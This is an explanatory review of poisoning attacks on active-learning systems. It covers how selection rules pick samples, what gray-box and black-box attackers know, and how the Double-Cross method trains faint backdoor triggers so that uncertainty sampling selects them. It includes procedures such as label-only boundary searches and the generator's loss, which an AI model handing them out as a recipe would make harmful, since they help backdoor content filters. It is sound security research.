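# Poisoning active learning: what an attacker can do with and without knowing the selection rule

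## How active learning chooses data, and how poisoning exploits it

Active learning is meant to reduce the work of labelling training data by having a machine-learning model select which unlabelled samples people label next. Raw images, recordings and documents are often plentiful, but labelling them takes time and sometimes expertise. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. An organisation that can afford to label only a few per cent of its data therefore has good reason to choose the samples likely to teach the model most. The procedure for choosing samples is the selection rule, also called the query strategy, acquisition function or utility function. The people who label the samples are called annotators, or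 "the oracle" in theoretical work.

Many systems take their unlabelled data from outsiders, some of whom may be hostile. Data poisoning means submitting samples to change what a model learns. Under active learning, most submitted samples never reach training, so a poisoned sample does harm only if the selection rule picks it. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out how the rule works, or to find an attack that works without knowing it.

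### The loop

Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026), in *k-Volume*, set out the general structure of active learning in batches:

1. Annotators label an initial batch, and the developer trains a first model on it.
2. The selection rule gives every remaining unlabelled sample a number, the selection score, usually computed from the current model's output.
3. The rule takes the highest-scoring samples, up to the size of one batch.
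4. Annotators label them.
5. The new labels join the training set, and the developer retrains the model.
6. The cycle starts again at the scoring step and runs until the labelling budget is gone.

Ideally, the developer would choose the set of samples whose labels would give the model the lowest error. But as Tron and colleagues point out, comparing candidate sets this way requires labeling all of them, which is the expense active learning exists to avoid. The selection rule instead uses a proxy score, computed before labeling from the input and the current model. Because the score doesn't depend on the true label, a sample that an attacker built to look useful can receive the same score as one that would improve the model.

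When no one has tampered with the data, the stand-in often works well. In a toy example, Settles drew 400 points from two overlapping clusters and trained a simple classifier on 30 labels. Its accuracy was 0.7 when the labeled points were chosen at random and 0.9 when they were the points the model was least certain about. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy with 30 labels was 0.73 with random choice and 0.81 with the uncertainty rule.

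Data can reach the selection rule in two ways. In the pool setting, the developer has already collected a large body of unlabelled samples, and the rule ranks them all and takes the top ones, as in the steps above. In the stream setting, samples arrive one at a time, and the rule keeps a sample for labelling if its score passes a threshold and otherwise drops it. Settles found the pool setting more common in applied papers, but noted that the stream setting suits devices with little memory or processing power.

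When the learner selects from a pool, whether it picks a poisoned sample depends on how uncertain the model is about all the other samples, which an outside attacker usually cannot see. In a stream, the poisoned sample only has to score above a fixed threshold, however high other samples score.

### Selection scores

The most widely used rules are forms of uncertainty sampling, which sends samples with uncertain predictions for labeling. These rules start from the confidence vector, which lists the probability the model assigns to each possible class for one input. The largest of these probabilities is p₁, and the second largest is p₂.

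Least confidence scores a sample as 1 − p₁, where p₁ is its highest class probability. Margin sampling selects the samples with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities, p₁ − p₂. This gap can be subtracted from 1 so that the highest scores are selected, as with the other rules. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across all classes k, using −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

A three-class model might return the confidence vector (0.48, 0.40, 0.12). The least-confidence score is then 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The margin is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, which gives a score of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.352 + 0.367 + 0.254 = 0.973. The table compares these figures with those for an input about which the model has little doubt.

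| Measure | Formula | (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | Greatest possible uncertainty, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.97 | 0.39 | 1.10 |

All three measures rank the first input as more uncertain. With only two classes they always agree, because each picks the input closest to an even split. With three or more, they can rank the same samples differently because they use different parts of the vector. All three are still in use. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, applies plain margin sampling to pretrained models for spreadsheet-like data. It computes the margin of every row in the pool and sends the row with the smallest margin for labeling.

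Uncertainty sampling has a known weakness even without an attacker. Settles describes a point that lies exactly on the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, but far from all other data. The rule selects this point as the most uncertain, although its label provides little information about the rest of the data. An attacker can create such outliers, and the rule will score them as highly as typical samples on the boundary.

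Diversity-based rules improve coverage by picking samples that differ from those already labelled, or from one another. The simplest version scores a sample by its distance to the nearest labelled one. Another version divides the pool into as many clusters as the batch has places and picks the sample nearest each cluster's centre. *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) tests this version on materials science data. Hybrid rules combine uncertainty and diversity, for example through a weighted sum of the two scores. With these rules, selection depends on a sample's position among the other samples as well as its confidence vector.

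### Poisoning, clean labels and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than a hundred papers on data poisoning and sorts the attacks by aim.

One goal of poisoning is to make the model err as often as possible on ordinary inputs, until its legitimate users can no longer rely on it. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning. It is hard to hide, since anyone who measures the model's accuracy will notice the drop.

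The other is to plant a backdoor. The attacker puts a chosen pattern, the trigger, into a number of training samples that all carry the same label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Afterwards any input with the trigger tends to receive the attacker's label, while inputs without it go through as before, and an accuracy test on clean data reveals nothing. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. (The survey also has a class of targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants particular unaltered inputs misclassified.)

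In many early attacks, the attacker also supplied false labels, which doesn't work when somebody else does the labelling. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem because every poisoned sample receives its true label, and the harm comes from changes to the input that are too slight to alter what a person sees in it.

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) gives an example that combines a clean-label attack with a backdoor. A company trains a classifier to block racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a faint noise pattern, and annotators correctly label them as acceptable. After retraining, the model associates the pattern with acceptable advertisements. The attacker then adds the pattern to racist advertisements, which pass the filter.

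An attacker can pursue both aims against active learning, though backdoors seem the better fit. Cinà and colleagues found that clean-label attacks on the overall accuracy of deep networks had so far required altering a large share of the training set, which they consider a very demanding assumption. Backdoors can work with far less. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted clean-label backdoors by poisoning 0.5% or 1% of the unlabelled pool, with no significant loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

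### Three conditions for a poisoned sample

A poisoned sample works in an active learning system only if the selection rule picks it, the annotator gives it the label the attacker needs, and training on it has the intended effect.

Ordinary poisoning research leaves out the first. In the survey's formal description, the victim chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the training loss L over the clean data D together with the poisoned data P:

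θ* = arg min L(D ∪ P; θ)

All of P is in there. The attacker's problem is to design samples that do damage once the victim trains on them, and that the victim will train on them is an assumption. Active learning puts a filter in between. If D is the data with labels so far, U the honest unlabelled data and S the selection rule, the victim's problem becomes:

θ* = arg min L(D ∪ S(U ∪ P); θ)

with annotators' labels attached to whatever S lets through. A sample in P that S passes over has no effect on θ at all, however well the attacker designed it.

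Suppose a pool holds 10,000 samples, 50 of them poisoned, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. Random selection would pick about 5 poisoned samples, which is 0.5% of the new labels and the same share as in the pool. If the attacker could get all 50 selected, the share would rise to 5%. If the selection rule happened to avoid them, it would fall to zero. The rule can therefore help or hurt the attacker. A small labelling budget keeps most of the poison out under random selection, but it also makes each poisoned sample that is selected count for more.

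Zhi and colleagues used the same proportions in their experiments, poisoning half a per cent of the pool and labelling a tenth of it over ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, random selection had picked between 7.6% and 10% of the poisoned images by the last round, and the backdoor succeeded on 14.6% to 17.7% of triggered test images. When the researchers forced all the poison into the first round, the success rate rose to 46%. The pool contained the same amount of poison in both cases, so the difference came from selection.

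An uncertainty rule does not automatically favour the attacker either, and may pick poisoned samples less often than random selection would if they have not been tuned to the rule. Zhi and colleagues added a trigger to images on which the model's predictions were already uncertain. With the same type of trigger and no further tuning, the entropy rule picked 85.4% of these samples on a dataset of house numbers but only 2% on a dataset of clothing, where random selection picked around a tenth. One plausible reason is that adding a trigger changes the model's confidence and can remove the uncertainty for which the attacker chose the image.

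On the second condition, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, notes that researchers generally assume annotators are accurate. Accurate annotators block any attack that needs wrong labels. For example, the review describes an attack that puts poisoned samples on the decision boundary, where the selection rule often picks them, but this attack needs somewhat noisy labels to do damage. Accurate annotators help a clean-label attack, however, because it relies on the poisoned samples being labelled correctly.

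The sample must still be easy for a person to recognise, and this can conflict with the first condition. Settles recounts an experiment from 1992 in which a neural network generated its own queries about handwritten characters. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, so human annotators could not sensibly label them. That experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker faces the same difficulty, because the model must be uncertain about an input that the annotator can still label with confidence. This limits how far the search for a high selection score can distort the image.

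The third condition can fail even when the other two hold. Zhi and colleagues compared two clean-label methods, one that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image and one that distorts the image slightly and adds a small patch. With 1% of the pool poisoned, the patch method's success rate stayed at about 10%, roughly what one would expect with ten classes and no backdoor, even when the researchers forced every poisoned sample into the first round. The wave pattern came close to 100% when its samples were forced in the same way. The patch method did better against certain target classes, but better selection would not have helped it in this comparison.

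Semi-supervised learning shows how much work the first two conditions make for an attacker, because it has no selection rule to satisfy and no annotator to get past. Like active learning, it trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, but it uses the unlabelled samples directly and sends none of them to people. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) could make such models misclassify inputs of his choice by inserting unlabelled samples amounting to 0.1% of the dataset.

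Knowing the selection rule helps an attacker meet the first condition, because it tells them which quantity decides whether a sample is selected. It does not make a trigger easier to learn or change what an annotator sees. If the attacker can also see the confidence vector, they can calculate that quantity themselves. Suppose a stream keeps every sample with a margin below 0.3. An attacker who knows this and gets back (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) for a test image can subtract 0.40 from 0.48 to get a margin of 0.08, and be fairly sure before submitting anything that the image will go to an annotator. An attacker who sees only the predicted class and does not know that margins matter has to guess whether the image will be selected.

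## What gray-box and black-box mean when the selection rule is the secret

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call an attacker gray-box if they can calculate a sample's margin before submitting it, and black-box if they have to guess. Both terms come from wider research on attacks against machine learning, where they describe how much of the model an attacker can see. But the selection rule belongs to the labelling system, so an attacker could have a complete copy of the model and still not know how the system chooses samples.

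### Two definitions in Double-Cross

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define "gray-box" and "black-box" twice, in different ways. Their background section follows general usage. Let M be the model's architecture, θ its learned parameters, conf(x) the confidence vector for an input x, and label(x) the predicted class.

A white-box attacker can see and control the whole model, including M, θ and the intermediate steps of its computation. A gray-box attacker can only run inputs through the model and see conf(x) for each one. A black-box attacker can also run inputs, but sees only label(x). None of these definitions mentions the selection rule.

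In the threat model, neither attacker knows M or θ. Both can send inputs to the model and submit unlabelled samples of their choosing, but they cannot influence retraining in any other way. The gray-box attacker knows the selection rule and gets conf(x) back from the model, while the black-box attacker does not know the rule and gets label(x) back.

The gray-box attacker knows the selection rule and sees the victim's confidence scores, while the black-box attacker has neither. These two kinds of knowledge can vary independently, since a company could publish its rule but return only labels, or return full confidence vectors but keep the rule private. Double-Cross therefore covers two of four possible attackers. If its gray-box version does better than its black-box version, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the rule and how much from seeing the confidences. The pairing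 is still reasonable as a good case and a bad case for an outsider, and calculating a margin does require both the formula and the confidence vector.

### The same words in other poisoning research

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by how much they know about the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A white-box attacker knows all three. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, such as the architecture or a subset of the training data. A black-box attacker knows none of it and typically queries the model and observes its predictions. By that standard both Double-Cross attackers look black-box, since neither knows the architecture or parameters and both learn about the model through queries.

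Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into training data, model and test data, and use only two main levels, white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything. A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack, training a surrogate (a stand-in for the victim's model) and designing the poison against it. The other option is a query attack, in which the attacker refines the poison by sending inputs to the real model, without using any additional knowledge. The black-box Double-Cross attacker fits the description of a query attack, but the gray-box one fits less well because it also knows the selection rule.

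Neither survey's list includes the selection rule. Cinà and colleagues list the training algorithm, which could be read broadly enough to include the selection rule, but they do not read it that way. They did find a similar gap in earlier work, which had not explicitly mentioned knowledge of the test samples, although some attacks depend on it.

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) uses all three terms for attacks on continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another. The attacker tries to make the model forget an earlier task. The white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the data for both the earlier task and the new ones. The gray-box attacker lacks the parameters, and the black-box attacker lacks the architecture as well. Both have some data resembling the earlier task's, enough to train a surrogate. The gray-box attacker here knows the architecture, unlike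 the one in *Double-Cross*. These learners train on all the data for each task, so they have no selection rule to discover.

Knowing more about the model did not reliably help in Liu and Ditzler's experiments. In one, the model learned to tell apart successive pairs of handwritten digits, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data for later tasks. Accuracy on the first pair fell from 87.1% to 65.7% under the white-box attack, 66.7% under the gray-box attack and 63.7% under the black-box attack. The differences between the three were smaller than the reported margins of error. On rotated digits, attacks with more knowledge did more damage, lowering accuracy from 93.3% to 83.4%, 85.0% and 87.0% respectively, but the gaps were modest. A surrogate evidently made up for much of what the attackers didn't know about the model.

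An attacker who trains a similar model on similar data may get similar confidence vectors, but still cannot infer the selection rule from them, because they don't show whether the victim ranks samples by margin, by entropy or by distance from samples it has already labelled.

The different uses of these words would matter less if papers always listed their assumptions. *Adversarial Learning (2017)*, a critical review of attack research, criticizes studies for making convenient assumptions, for instance about the attacker's knowledge, that "may be grossly unrealistic". Readers can judge whether an assumption is realistic only if the paper states it, and under active learning the word "gray-box" leaves several assumptions unstated.

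### What an attacker may know, and what it adds

Whether a system selects a sample depends on a short calculation. Let u be the selection rule, taken for now to be a formula applied to the confidence vector. In a stream, the system keeps x for labelling if

u(conf(x)) > H

where H is a fixed threshold. In a pool, it keeps x if u(conf(x)) is among the B highest scores, where B is the number of samples that annotators will label in that round. An attacker may know u, H or B, conf(x), the parameters that produce conf(x), or the other samples in the pool. Many developers also build on a public feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns inputs into feature vectors, and an attacker may know that part of the model alone. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, discussed how the application itself limits what an adversary can do, and the same goes for what an adversary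 can find out. An advertising platform might show an outsider only whether it accepted an advertisement, while a commercial prediction service might return the whole confidence vector.

An attacker can know the selection rule u in more or less detail. The gray-box attacker in Double-Cross knows the exact formula. Another attacker might know only that the system uses some form of uncertainty sampling, or assume so because it is common. That is enough to aim for samples the model is uncertain about, but not always enough to tell which of two such samples will score higher.

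Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not include the threshold or budget, H, in their definition of gray-box knowledge. Their attack works without H because it pushes the margin as low as it can. An attacker who knew that the system kept everything with a margin below 0.3 could stop at 0.29 and make the trigger fainter instead.

The value of H also varies between systems. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used a margin threshold of 0.3 in their simulations, but found a default of 0.5 when they set up a model on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service whose labelling system uses active learning. An image with a margin of 0.4 would go to an annotator on SageMaker, while the simulated system would drop it. SageMaker's default rule was margin sampling, so an outsider who guesses that a customer has kept the default settings may have both the rule and the threshold without inside access. Customers can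 change the threshold, however.

On SageMaker, the threshold also determines whether a person or the model labels a sample. If a sample fails the selection test, the current model labels it and the service uses it in the next round of training. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore predict which of the two will label a sample. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that this could allow another attack, using triggered inputs that the model confidently gives the attacker's label, but they did not pursue it.

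A labelling budget is less informative. If a pool holds 10,000 samples and annotators will label 100, the attacker knows that a poisoned sample must rank in the top 1%, but the score needed to do so depends on the rest of the pool.

An attacker who knows the selection formula can calculate an image's score from the model's confidence vector, but the predicted label alone reveals very little about the score. With ten classes, a model can predict "cat" with a probability of 0.11 or 0.99, and the first image is a far better candidate for selection. Either output can go out of date, because if the developer retrains the model between the attacker's query and the selection step, the rule will use a new confidence vector.

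An attacker who has M and the parameters θ can calculate conf(x) without contacting the victim. For any one input, the result is no more accurate than the vector a gray-box attacker gets from a query. The advantage is that the attacker can search through as many inputs as they like without the victim noticing, and can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. By comparison, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allowed for up to about 520,000 queries to the victim when preparing a trigger.

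An attacker can know a model's parameters without knowing the selection rule. Zhi and colleagues call their attack, ALA, white-box, and they give the attacker the architecture and parameters of the current model just before selection, but they don't list the rule among the things the attacker knows. The attack algorithm maximises entropy, though they note that any measure of uncertainty would do. The victim in their experiments selects by entropy, margin or least confidence. The attacker therefore has complete knowledge of the model but knows only that the rule uses some measure of uncertainty.

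**The feature extractor.** Here the model has two parts, the extractor f and a small classifier g, trained on the victim's own labels, that turns the features into confidences:

conf(x) = g(f(x))

An attacker who knows the feature extractor f but not the classifier g cannot calculate any selection scores, but can predict when two inputs will score the same under an uncertainty rule. If f(x) and f(x′) are equal, g receives the same features for both inputs and returns the same confidence vector, so any uncertainty rule gives them the same score. The attacker can therefore make a group of samples score alike without knowing g or which uncertainty rule is in use. To predict whether that score will be high, they also need an argument about how g treats the chosen features. Knowing f is more directly useful against a diversity rule that measures distances between feature vectors, because the attacker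 can calculate those distances.

**The competing samples** matter in pool-based selection because they determine the cut-off. An attacker who cannot see them has to estimate it, for example by collecting and scoring similar data. If the 1% of the attacker's own 1,000 images with the smallest margins all fall below 0.02, a poisoned image with a margin of 0.01 has a fair chance of being selected from a similar pool.

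That estimate can be badly wrong if the pool is unusual. Zhi and colleagues built theirs from distorted test images and kept only those that the pretrained model misclassified, so ordinary images would have been a poor guide to the samples competing for selection. Their attacker has better information than ordinary images would provide, although the paper is inconsistent about how much. The threat model says the attacker can access and modify a subset of the incoming samples, but the algorithm takes the whole unlabelled pool as input and ranks it by entropy before the attacker picks images to poison.

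The formula u(conf(x)) does not apply under a diversity rule. An attacker who knows the rule and the whole model may still be unable to score a sample without knowing which samples the victim has already labelled.

### Rule known, only labels visible

If an attacker knows that the victim uses margin sampling but each query returns only the predicted label, the attacker can learn a lot about the margin from several queries, though nothing useful from just one. This is because the label changes where two classes tie for first place, and the margin there is zero.

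The attacker can look for such a point by gradually blending an image that the model labels "dog" into one that it labels "cat". If the confidences change smoothly along the way, there must be a tie somewhere between the two. Testing the midpoint shows which half of the path contains a change of label, and repeating the test on that half narrows it again. Ten queries reduce the search to about a thousandth of the original path. The attacker ends up with an image whose margin is close to zero, the best possible score under this rule, without seeing any confidence values.

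With other rules, the same search guarantees only a minimum score. At a tie, the two leading probabilities are equal and sum to at most 1, so neither can exceed 0.5. The least-confidence score is therefore at least 0.5. Entropy is at least 0.69, since it is a weighted average of −ln pₖ and no term can be smaller than −ln 0.5. With ten classes, the maximum is 0.9 for least confidence and 2.30 for entropy. Under the entropy rule, a tie between two classes might clear a low threshold but score lower than many other samples in a pool.

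So labels can be enough to find samples that a margin rule will select, if the attacker knows the rule uses margins and can make enough queries. Turning such a sample into working poison is harder. A practical search would have to stay close to a recognisable example of the class the attacker needs, so that annotators can still label the image. The search also finds one image at a time, while a backdoor needs the same trigger on many images.

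### Confidences visible, rule unknown

In the opposite case, the attacker sees the whole vector but does not know what the system does with it. They can calculate every common uncertainty score for an input. The difficulty is deciding which to improve when the scores disagree, as they do for these two inputs:

| Score | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Which input the rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
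| Margin (smaller is better) | 0.01 | 0.10 | The first |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | The second |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.09 | The second |

An attacker who guesses margin sampling would submit the first input, but an entropy rule would rank it below the second. The attacker could hedge by submitting only samples that do well on all three scores. A vector with equal probabilities for every class has the maximum score under all of them, so the attacker could aim for something close to that. With ten classes, this is probably much harder than producing a tie between two, at least if the image has to remain recognisable to an annotator. Even when the hedge works, an attacker who doesn't know the rule has to meet a stricter target than the rule requires.

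With two classes, the attacker loses nothing by not knowing which of the three uncertainty rules is in use, because all three rank samples in the same order. If a spam filter returns a probability, the attacker can use it to rank samples by uncertainty, but may still not know the threshold.

All of this depends on the rule using confidences. If the victim selects for diversity or at random, a high uncertainty score may not help at all, and the attacker cannot tell this from the vectors. An attacker who could see which samples went to annotators might be able to find out by submitting samples that different rules would rank differently. Neither version of Double-Cross lets the attacker see this, so they would have to look for traces of the selected samples in the retrained model's behaviour, which would be slow and uncertain when each sample is a tiny part of the training data.

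Neither of these two attackers simply knows more than the other. If the victim uses a margin rule, an attacker who knows the rule but sees only labels can find an ideal sample, while one who sees full confidence vectors but doesn't know the rule may spend effort satisfying rules the victim doesn't use. If queries are scarce, the second attacker can easily have the advantage, because one confidence vector contains more information than many labels.

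### Where the published attacks fall

The usual labels can even rank an attacker who does not know the selection rule as better informed than one who does. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) describes an attack that gives many poisoned samples the same features. The attacker knows the feature extractor, which could be a popular open-source model, but has no access to the classifier trained on top of it and does not know the active learning algorithm. Zhao and colleagues give a very similar example of gray-box knowledge, in which the attacker has a pretrained model but not the data used to adapt it. By their definitions, Müller and Böttinger's attacker could be gray-box, while the Double-Cross attacker, who knows the selection rule, would be black-box.

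An earlier paper, *Adversarial Active Learning* by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), is harder to classify. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say it discusses how an attacker might steer selection towards samples that waste labelling effort or harm the model, and proposes such an attack without carrying it out from start to finish. They describe the attacker's aim but not the attacker's knowledge, which the table therefore marks "not established". "Not listed" means that the threat model does not mention the item.

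| Attack | Selection rule | Threshold or budget | Model outputs | Parameters | Feature extractor | Competing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, gray-box | Known | Not listed | Confidence vector | Unknown | Unknown | Not listed; no ranking in a stream |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, black-box | Unknown | Not listed | Label only | Unknown | Unknown | Not listed; no ranking in a stream |
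| Miller and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Müller and Böttinger, feature collision | Unknown | Not listed | None | Unknown for the classifier | Known | Not listed |
| Zhi and colleagues, ALA | Not listed; the attack assumes an uncertainty rule | Not listed | Confidence vector, calculated from the parameters | Known | Known as part of the model | A subset in the threat model; the whole pool in the algorithm |

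## Attacks that know the selection rule

An attacker who knows the selection rule can design samples that the rule will pick. How these samples affect the model depends on the labels they receive, and labeling was the weakest part of early attacks on active learning.

In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) considered spam filters and intrusion detectors, where hostile users supply part of the data. They modelled the interaction between attacker and learner as a game and proposed two ways to interfere with selection: the adding attack, which inserts samples, and the deleting attack, which removes them. Both attacks lowered the sampling efficiency of an active learner built on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. With lower sampling efficiency, a learner needs more labels to reach a given accuracy.

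In 2014, Miller and colleagues published what they called an open problem paper on active learning under attack. They argued that security applications need active learning more than most do, because attackers keep changing their material to evade the classifier and people have to keep labelling the new versions. They also proposed a software testbed for experiments on the subject.

The 2017 review *Adversarial Learning* describes the attack in that paper. The victim is a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The data has two features, so the boundary is a line. The selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which here picks the unlabelled sample nearest the line. In each round the attacker adds one sample close to the line, at the spot where a label would lower accuracy most. The rule picks that sample, an annotator labels it, the victim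 retrains, and the attacker repeats the process with the new line.

This attacker knows the rule, the exact position of the boundary after every round, and the true joint distribution of inputs and labels, which gives the probability of each class at every point. The attacker needs only the rule and the boundary to get a sample selected, and uses the distribution to calculate which sample would do the most harm. The reviewers called the assumption that the attacker knows the distribution "wholly unrealistic", even for an insider, since anyone who knew it could write down the best possible classifier without training one. They also doubted that an outsider could track the boundary. This would take many queries between labelling rounds, and the number of queries grows with the number of features. The 2014 example had two features, while images and documents can have tens of thousands or more.

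### The mislabelling objection

The reviewers also questioned how the 2014 attack simulated its annotator. Near the true boundary, where both classes are plausible, a simulated annotator could always give the likelier class or choose at random using the true probabilities. As far as the reviewers could tell, the attack's annotator did neither and could give a sample the wrong label. They considered this crucial to the attack's success, though they admitted that the 2014 paper was not very clear about it. They thought frequent mislabelling was unrealistic in practice.

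The label can determine whether a point the attacker gets selected helps or harms the learner. Suppose the true boundary is the vertical line x = 0 and the classifier currently puts it at x = 1. The attacker submits a point at x = 1 that belongs to the right-hand class, and the rule selects it. If the annotator labels it correctly, the classifier learns that this class reaches further left than it had assumed, and its boundary moves towards 0. The wrong label would move the boundary further away.

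An attacker facing accurate annotators can still look for samples whose labels help as little as possible. The reviewers tested this version. Their attacker sees the learner's labelled data, its unlabelled data and its current boundary, but does not know the true distribution. If the boundary consists of the points where w·x + b = 0, the attacker moves every sample x in the data straight onto it:

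x′ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

Each x′ is at distance zero from the boundary, so no genuine sample can be closer. This gives the attacker a large set of candidates that uncertainty sampling is bound to favour. The attacker then estimates how useful each one would be to the learner:

usefulness of x′ = Σ p(y | x′) × A(y)

The sum runs over the labels y that the annotator might give, and p(y | x′) is the current model's probability for each. To find A(y), the attacker retrains the model with that label added and measures the average probability the new model gives to the known labels and to the labels the old model expected for the remaining samples. The attacker submits the candidate with the lowest score.

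The reviewers first ran the attack on the two-feature problem from the 2014 paper, which has two overlapping round clusters centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The learner started with five labelled samples from each class and queried one more label per round. The annotator always labelled the sample with its more likely class. After nine labels, the learned boundary had tilted away from the vertical. Over ten trials, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but the learner then recovered. Once the learned boundary was close to the right one, the attacker's samples could help refine it. The reviewers concluded that the attack had only delayed learning here, and suggested that wrong labels would probably have made the damage last.

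The learner requested one label per round, and in each of the first 15 rounds it chose a sample the attacker had made. By then, 15 of its 25 labelled samples came from the attacker. An organisation that could afford only those 15 labels would have spent its whole budget before the learner recovered.

The attack slowed learning far more on a harder problem, telling handwritten fives from sixes, than it had on the problem with two features. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature. Uncertainty sampling again picked the attacker's sample in every round. The attack turned it from the best of the rules the reviewers compared into the worst.

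The digit experiment is weaker evidence about human annotators, however. The annotator was another support vector machine, trained on all the data, and it had to label every image it received. Moving an image onto the boundary sometimes produced a five and a six on top of each other. The machine labelled these images by which side of its own boundary they fell on, but a person might see no digit at all. The reviewers note elsewhere that people can reject a sample they cannot confidently classify, which would stop the attack. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works when labels follow the best straight boundary, but not whether people would supply those labels.

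### How Double-Cross builds a trigger

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues avoid this problem with a clean-label attack. If the target label is "Rottweiler", every image the attacker submits shows a real Rottweiler with a faint pattern over it, so an accurate annotator gives the label the attacker needs.

The selection rule still has to pick the poisoned image. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) compared poisoning samples before selection with poisoning samples that the rule had already picked. Backdoors worked consistently better in the already selected samples, even at low poisoning rates. Mendez points out that real attackers usually have no control over the selected samples, so most would have to poison before selection and accept that the rule will not pick some of their poisoned samples.

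An ordinary backdoor trigger doesn't make the selection rule more likely to pick a poisoned example. If an attacker puts a small black square in the corner of a cat picture, the model will probably still recognise the cat with high confidence, so an uncertainty rule won't select the picture. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that an attacker could look for a position where the square makes the model less certain. In Double-Cross, they vary the whole pattern and search for a faint one that also lowers the margin.

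A neural network called the generator makes the pattern. It takes random numbers as input and never sees the image to which the attacker will add the result. Training works on batches of images that all belong to the target class:

1. The generator makes a pattern for an image.
2. The attacker measures the pattern's strength. If it is outside the permitted range, the attacker records a penalty and moves on to the next image.
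3. If the strength is acceptable, the attacker adds the pattern to the image pixel by pixel and sends the result to the victim's model as an ordinary query.
4. The model returns a confidence vector, from which the attacker calculates the margin.
5. At the end of the batch, the attacker combines the results into one number, the loss, and adjusts the generator to reduce it.

The pattern's strength is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The default settings allow a norm between 10 and 30. The upper limit keeps the pattern hard to see. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues added the lower limit because the generator could otherwise satisfy the upper one by producing no pattern. The attacker can tune both limits by looking at the patterns, without querying the victim.

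For a batch of images xᵢ with patterns tᵢ, the loss is:

L = Σ m(tᵢ) + (1/n) Σ 100 × margin(xᵢ + tᵢ)

Here m is the penalty for a pattern outside the permitted range, and n is the number of images whose patterns are within it. Only those n images count towards the second sum, so each image contributes to exactly one of the two terms.

Suppose a batch has four images. The pattern for one has a norm of 35, which is too strong, so it adds a visibility penalty and the attacker makes no query for that image. The other three patterns are faint enough, and their images have margins of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.08. Multiplying these by 100 gives 50, 20 and 8, which average 26. The loss for the batch is 26 plus the visibility penalty.

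The loss adds up the visibility penalties but averages the margins, so that even one image with an obvious pattern in a batch has a large effect. Such an image may alert an annotator and expose the whole attack. An image that the selection rule rejects matters less, because the attacker can submit another.

Since the attacker cannot calculate the victim's gradients, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues adapted an earlier method that queries a model to find noise that makes it misclassify an image. Its designers had used it to tailor noise to one image at a time, but Double-Cross needs a pattern that works on many. The generator trains for 400 passes through the data by default, so the limit of about 520,000 queries allows about 1,300 per pass, close to the average number of training images in an ImageNet class.

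### What the margin tells the attacker

The example below follows one picture of a Rottweiler under a rule that selects every image with a margin below 0.3. The confidence vectors are invented and list the model's probabilities for Rottweiler, Dobermann and all other classes combined.

| Pattern | Confidence vector | Margin | Selectability loss | Predicted label | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
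| None | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.50 | 50 | Rottweiler | No |
| Early attempt | (0.60, 0.28, 0.12) | 0.32 | 32 | Rottweiler | No |
| Later attempt | (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) | 0.08 | 8 | Rottweiler | Yes |
| Too much change | (0.15, 0.75, 0.10) | 0.60 | 60 | Dobermann | No |

The early attempt fails because its margin is still above 0.3. But the loss has dropped from 50 to 32, so the attacker knows the pattern is changing in the right direction. The later attempt brings the loss down to 8, and the rule selects the image. The predicted label is "Rottweiler" in all three rows, so an attacker who saw only labels would not have noticed any progress.

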